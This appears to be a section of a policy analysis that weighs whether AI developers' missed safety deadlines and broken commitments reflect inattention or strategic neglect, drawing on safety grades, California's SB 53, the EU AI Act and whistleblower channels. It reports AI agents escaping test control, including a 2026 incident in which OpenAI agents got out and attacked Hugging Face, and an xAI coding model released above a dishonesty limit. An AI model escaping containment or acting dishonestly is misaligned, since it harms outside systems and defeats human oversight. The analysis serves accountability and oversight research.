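| Company | Information sharing | Existential safety | Overall |
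|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F |

Every company did worse on existential safety than on information sharing, but the companies that shared more information generally did better on existential safety too. Converting the letters to grade points gives a correlation of about 0.97, which is suspiciously high. Six of the nine companies got an F on existential safety. The same reviewers also graded both categories, so a good impression of a company in one could have raised its grade in the other. The existential safety grade mostly reflects plans and research rather than what a company did when a model reached a threshold.

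Answering the institute's survey would have taken the companies it graded little effort. The four that did not answer, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the four lowest overall scores. The link between not answering and scoring low is partly circular, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and reviewers have less to credit when a company doesn't answer.

Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers who gave the grades share its concerns. Mistral complained that the grading method penalises companies that let anyone download their models.

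### Small lapses beside costly decisions

The next table puts the four companies' small lapses beside what they did when more was at stake.

| Company | Small lapses | Costly steps taken | Costly commitments disputed, broken or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests three days late; perhaps a late risk discussion for Mythos | ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4; Mythos withheld from general release | Promise to pause dropped; ASL-4 never clearly defined |
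| OpenAI | Late report on Deep Research; no report on GPT-4.1 | Misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex; training paused in 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Google | Late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro; no published evaluations for the updated Deep Think | No clear case | Pledge to pause weakened, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Framework three months late | No clear case | Coding model released above the dishonesty limit |

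Anthropic has perhaps the mildest small lapses and the most restraint, while xAI was months late and then exceeded its own limit. This pattern suggests that small lapses are a bad sign, but four companies are far too few to establish it. Even a perfect match between their rankings on small lapses and on restraint would have a 1 in 24 probability of occurring by chance. The rankings also depend on debatable judgments, such as whether omitting a report on GPT-4.1 is worse than publishing a framework three months late.

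More cases like these would not help much, because all four companies have small lapses. To estimate a likelihood ratio, an observer would also need to see how developers that publish everything on time behave when they reach a threshold. The companies' decisions are also not comparable, because Anthropic faced a possible pause of years, while xAI faced a delay to one coding model. Nobody knows what xAI would have done in Anthropic's position.

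The way these cases come to light also distorts the comparison. The Midas Project, which tracks broken commitments, is behind much of the criticism of OpenAI, Google and xAI over both small lapses and costly commitments. If it judges a company too strictly, the company will look bad on both, and the two will seem related even if they are not. The public record also probably understates restraint, because a company that abandons a dangerous model has little reason to announce it, and nobody can say which companies this affects most.

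The companies' explanations may be more informative than the number of lapses. OpenAI defended the missing report on GPT-4.1 by reading the word "frontier" narrowly, and ten months later defended the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex by reading its framework narrowly. Google said its promise of a model card did not yet apply to an experimental release, and xAI argued in effect that its limit on dishonesty did not matter for a coding model. Companies could be reinterpreting their promises to get out of commitments both easy and difficult to keep. If so, a small lapse defended this way would be a useful warning. But some of these readings were reasonable, and a company that sincerely believed it had kept its word would defend itself in the same way.

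## Evidence that would tell inattention from strategic neglect

A company's defence of a lapse is weak evidence, because either a forgetful company or a calculating one can claim to have kept its word. Its conduct before and after the lapse is harder to fake. The table lists eight questions an observer could ask and the answers each explanation predicts.

| Question | Inattention predicts | Strategic neglect predicts |
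|---|---|---|
| Does the lapse end once someone tells the company? | Yes, about as fast as the work allows | Only if the complaint makes the lapse more costly |
| Do the company's errors favour it? | About half the time | More often than chance |
| Does it meet equally dull duties that carry legal penalties? | More often than voluntary ones, but with some slips | Yes, if the penalties are large enough |
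| Do lapses rise with the cost of keeping the promise? | Very little | Yes |
| Are reports later when the results are bad? | No | Yes |
| What does the company change afterwards? | It appoints an owner and sets up a calendar | It loosens the rule or changes nothing |
| Does it disclose the lapse itself? | Usually, once it notices | Rarely |
| Who knew before the deadline? | Nobody responsible | Somebody who could have acted |

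### After someone points out the lapse

The easiest test is to email the company about the lapse and compare its response time with the time the work requires. If a document takes a week to write and appears eight days after a journalist asks for it, the company may well have forgotten it. If the document appears after two months, forgetting can explain only the delay before the request.

As in the reminder experiments, a quick response may only mean that the company knows somebody is watching, so it helps to look at duties that nobody complained about. A company that discovers it has forgotten one document has a reason to check for others, while a company that only wants to end the bad publicity will fix only the item the journalist named. A very busy company might also stop there, though.

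The changes a company makes after a lapse are also evidence. A company that forgot a duty can easily fix the problem by assigning someone to it and putting it on a calendar, whereas a company that thinks the duty isn't worth the trouble would rather get rid of it. Anthropic did some of each after its 2024 review, when it concluded that it needed both better tracking and more flexible policies. In 2026 it gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations of its safety framework. It also began regularly briefing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and let the trust approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. These steps make lapses easier to catch, so a company that planned to neglect its duties would have little reason to take them, except for appearances.

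Loosening a rule can also be sensible if the lapse showed that the rule was badly designed. An observer can check whether the new wording would have excused the old lapse, and whether the company changed the rule before or after anyone complained. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog, which makes such changes fairly easy to check. The following year's record matters more. If a company has put someone in charge of deadlines and set up a calendar but still misses as many as before, forgetting was probably not the main problem.

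A company can't disclose a lapse it hasn't noticed, so its silence helps tell inattention from strategic neglect only when there is proof that it knew. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a case far more serious than late paperwork. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when AI agents escaped its control in tests, but had made only 27 public.

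OpenAI must have known about the other fifty or so when it counted them for the investigators, but it may have found some of them after its last public report or thought them too minor to publish. It may also have wanted to fix a weakness before describing it. Most of these explanations would involve deliberate choices, though not necessarily cynical ones.

### Which duties slip

Missing a deadline nearly always saves a company some work, so the fact that it benefits the company is weak evidence of strategic neglect. Mistakes that could either help or hurt the company, such as wrong figures in a table of safety results, are better evidence. If each mistake were equally likely to make the company's models look safer or less safe, the probability that at least nine out of ten would make them look safer is about 1%.

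To test whether a company's errors mostly flatter it, an auditor would have to recheck every figure, including the ones nobody has questioned, because critics mostly look for flattering mistakes. Even if the errors do lean that way, staff may have rechecked numbers that seemed too bad and accepted ones that looked good. That habit produces a one-sided record without anyone deciding to mislead, so the test can't distinguish strategic neglect from motivated inattention.

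A company's handling of safety documents can also be compared with how it meets duties that carry legal penalties. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has to file its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, which is at least as tedious as writing a model card and takes much more work. If a company files its accounts on time but publishes its safety documents late, it can clearly meet deadlines, so general disorganisation is a poor explanation for the delay.

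If a company files its accounts reliably but misses its safety documents, the comparison mostly shows that it has not given the safety documents the resources it gives its accounts. That is a decision about priorities, though someone may have made it years before the lapse and without thinking about model cards. The comparison doesn't establish that somebody decided to skip the safety documents. Rational inattention theory also predicts that people will keep track of duties that carry penalties and forget those that don't, and a finance department has staff who do little besides meet its filing duties.

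To test whether lapses become more common as duties take more work, an observer needs to compare duties that matter about equally, such as a ten-page report and a hundred-page report on similar models. If the neglect is strategic, there should be more lapses on the longer report, but a staff shortage would have the same effect. It is more useful to know when the company started writing than when it published. If staff began a long report in good time and finished it late, they may have underestimated the work. If they never began it, the lapse needs another explanation.

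Delays in reporting bad results are also hard to interpret. Suppose a company publishes reassuring results a week after the tests and alarming results after five weeks. It may have been putting off embarrassment, or it may have needed the time to repeat the tests to rule out a mistake, warn people at risk, or remove details that would help an attacker. An investigator would need to know how the company used the extra four weeks. If the report was complete after two weeks and then sat in an executive's inbox for three, repeated testing doesn't explain those three weeks.

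Companies may never publish their worst results, which would make the average delay look shorter than it is. If companies registered each test in advance, as researchers do with clinical trials, outsiders could see which results were missing.

### Why lapses cluster around launches

Both explanations predict many lapses around product launches. Staff are busiest then, so they are more likely to forget a duty. A calculating company also has more reason to neglect one, because that is when a delay costs the most and a worrying safety result would do the most commercial damage.

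Lapses would cluster around launches even if launches did nothing to cause them, because many safety documents fall due on release day. Suppose 30 of a company's 40 duties in a year fall due in launch weeks, and it misses one in five whatever the week. Six of its eight lapses will then fall in launch weeks. Observers should therefore compare the share of duties missed in launch weeks with the share missed in other weeks.

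If the rate really is higher in launch weeks, duties unconnected with the new product can help explain why. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Sending one late would do little for a launch except free some staff time. Overwork therefore becomes more plausible if these summaries are also late in launch weeks, and strategic neglect becomes more plausible if only documents about the new model are.

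An official at that office could make the comparison, but the public could not, because the summaries are confidential. Even if overwork turned out to be the cause, that would not explain why the company kept scheduling launches that its safety staff could not keep up with.

### A reminder test on dated duties

Researchers could adapt the experiments on court-date reminders to AI companies. They would first list duties with fixed dates, such as yearly reviews of a safety framework or progress updates promised by a certain month, and define what counts as a lapse. Then they would pick half of the duties at random and, two weeks before each was due, send the person responsible a private message giving only the duty and the date.

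Suppose there are 40 duties, and companies miss 8 of the 20 without a reminder and 2 of the 20 with one. The lapse rate is three-quarters lower with reminders, a very large apparent effect, but the difference just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If reminders made no difference, ten lapses would divide at least this unevenly between the two groups about 6.5% of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

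One fewer lapse among the reminded duties would have lowered the figure to about 0.02. With the same percentages and 80 duties instead of 40, it would be about 0.004. But four companies with ten suitable duties a year each would take two years to reach 80, and their procedures could change in that time. A separate group to test the effect of being watched would require even more duties.

The duties are also not independent. A reminder about one document may prompt an employee to check the date of another document that has no reminder, which would make reminders look less effective than they are. Assigning whole companies to one group or the other would avoid this, but there are far too few frontier developers for that.

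A bigger difficulty is that outsiders seldom know when a model will launch. They can't send a reminder two weeks before a surprise release, so their experiment would leave out the model cards that people argue about most. A company could run the experiment itself by having its scheduling software send the reminders, which nobody there would take as a threat. But the companies that observers worry about most would probably be unwilling to do this.

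### Who knew, and when

A single dated message could be more conclusive than all the evidence above. If a manager wrote five days before a release that the model card could wait, the company had not forgotten it. If the first message about the card dates from the day a journalist called, forgetting is much more likely.

Even good records can mislead. An employee may have known about a deadline without telling anyone who could act on it, so a record of that employee's knowledge doesn't show that the people responsible knew. Executives who would rather not know something are also unlikely to leave a written trail, so a lack of messages can't rule out motivated inattention. Still, these records are the best evidence available, and a few people outside management can obtain some of them or help create them.

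Employees are the closest to this evidence. Anthropic has a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, staff and board members can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and some research partners seem to be covered too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern Kaplan. AIWI says this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published.

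An internal report of a lapse shows when the company learned of it. If an employee reports a missing document on 10 March and it is still missing on 7 April, nobody can blame those four weeks on forgetting. But the report goes to the company's own leaders, so outsiders may never learn that it exists.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report their company when they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law, according to the California Legislature's summary. Failing to file a report that the law requires would be such a violation. The protection does not cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

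It also helps if insiders state beforehand what they would regard as a serious breach. One Anthropic employee did so in an online discussion after the company rewrote its framework in February 2026, and gave these examples of wilful or serious violations:

- releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to existing risks, without approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust
- breaking the promises to pause and take safety measures that apply when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors
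- knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report
- removing too much from the reports given to outside reviewers
- retaliating against somebody who reports a breach

An investigator could check several of these from records, such as whether the board approved a release. An outside reviewer who later saw a full report would also know whether the missing parts mattered. None of the examples is a missed date, though the employee did not present the list as complete.

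The list also leaves out changes to the framework. Some people thought the February rewrite was itself a wilful violation, and the employee argued in reply that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. Critics answered that many people had taken the old promise as binding. The employee accepted that a bad enough rewrite could destroy their trust in the company's leaders, but thought this one had improved the policy. The dispute matters for the tests because a company can keep a perfect compliance record by rewriting each burdensome commitment before it has to keep it.

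### What a court might find out

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. Missing the signs would be a failure of attention, while ignoring them would mean that somebody saw them and let the testing continue. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of states blamed the same incident on OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, which also leaves both explanations open.

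Discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, could show whether OpenAI was inattentive or strategically neglectful. The state could ask when the warnings arrived, who read them and what those people did next. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, so it may ask whether the staff involved knew what those policies required.

The state had already tried subpoenas. It says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Messages to outsiders won't reveal much about what managers told each other. Alabama has also issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), so inside evidence could come from there as well as from California.

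OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

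So far the complaint contains only allegations. The two sides may settle before any internal messages become public, or the court may keep the messages confidential. The case also concerns containing dangerous agents, which is not a small duty. It could still be valuable because the argument for discounting small lapses depends on companies paying close attention when the stakes are high, and the case might show how OpenAI handles warnings in that situation.

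### What departing staff can say

Former employees can speak much sooner than a court can rule. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, is unusually well placed to describe its safety documents. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

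Robinson explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one release to the next without enough time for caution, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson did not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices".

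This is some of the best evidence that overwork caused lapses at OpenAI, since Robinson had no obvious reason to make excuses for a company he was leaving in protest. But it isn't reassuring about costly thresholds, because well-meaning people who are too rushed to be careful with launches in general may also be too rushed when a launch is dangerous. The managers who set the pace may also have known what it would do to safety work, in which case their neglect was strategic even if the staff were only inattentive.

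One resignation is a small and unrepresentative sample. People who quit in protest probably think worse of a company than those who stay, who have jobs and shares to protect. Some online commenters suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much of their stock they have sold.

Fear of punishment may keep other witnesses quiet. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three employees, whom 爱范儿 describes as alignment and safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, replied that the kind of information matters a great deal. Nothing public shows that the three were whistleblowers, but colleagues thinking of saving an awkward email might now hesitate.

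### Where the law draws the line

Regulators don't always need to know why a company failed to meet an obligation. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, the kind of detail Google left out for months in 2025.

Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish a required document or follow its own framework. The section does not mention intent, so a company that forgot a report could still be penalized. Only the attorney general can bring such a case.

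The law's good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, and the statement must also have been reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company forgets to run a test that its framework requires, and a spokesperson who has checked with the staff then says that the company followed the framework. The exception might protect that statement, but it would not excuse the missed test.

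According to the California Assembly, lawmakers added this exception at the same time as they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If a company sees a one-in-ten chance of paying the full $1 million, its expected loss is $100,000. That is enough to justify writing a report that costs $20,000, but hardly enough to justify holding back a model that could earn $50 million.

The penalty gives even a company that cares only about money a reason to publish on time, so punctual publication is now weaker evidence of how a company would act at a costly threshold. A missing report is also somewhat more likely to be a real oversight than it was under voluntary pledges, because deliberately skipping one is less often profitable.

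Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaches they commit "intentionally or negligently", up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence roughly means a failure to take reasonable care. A company that forgot a document because it had made no one responsible for it could well be negligent, while one with a sensible system that failed for reasons outside its control might not be.

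Neither law excuses a company merely because nobody had the duty in mind. If forgetting were a complete defence, a company could protect itself by never putting anyone in charge of its duties.
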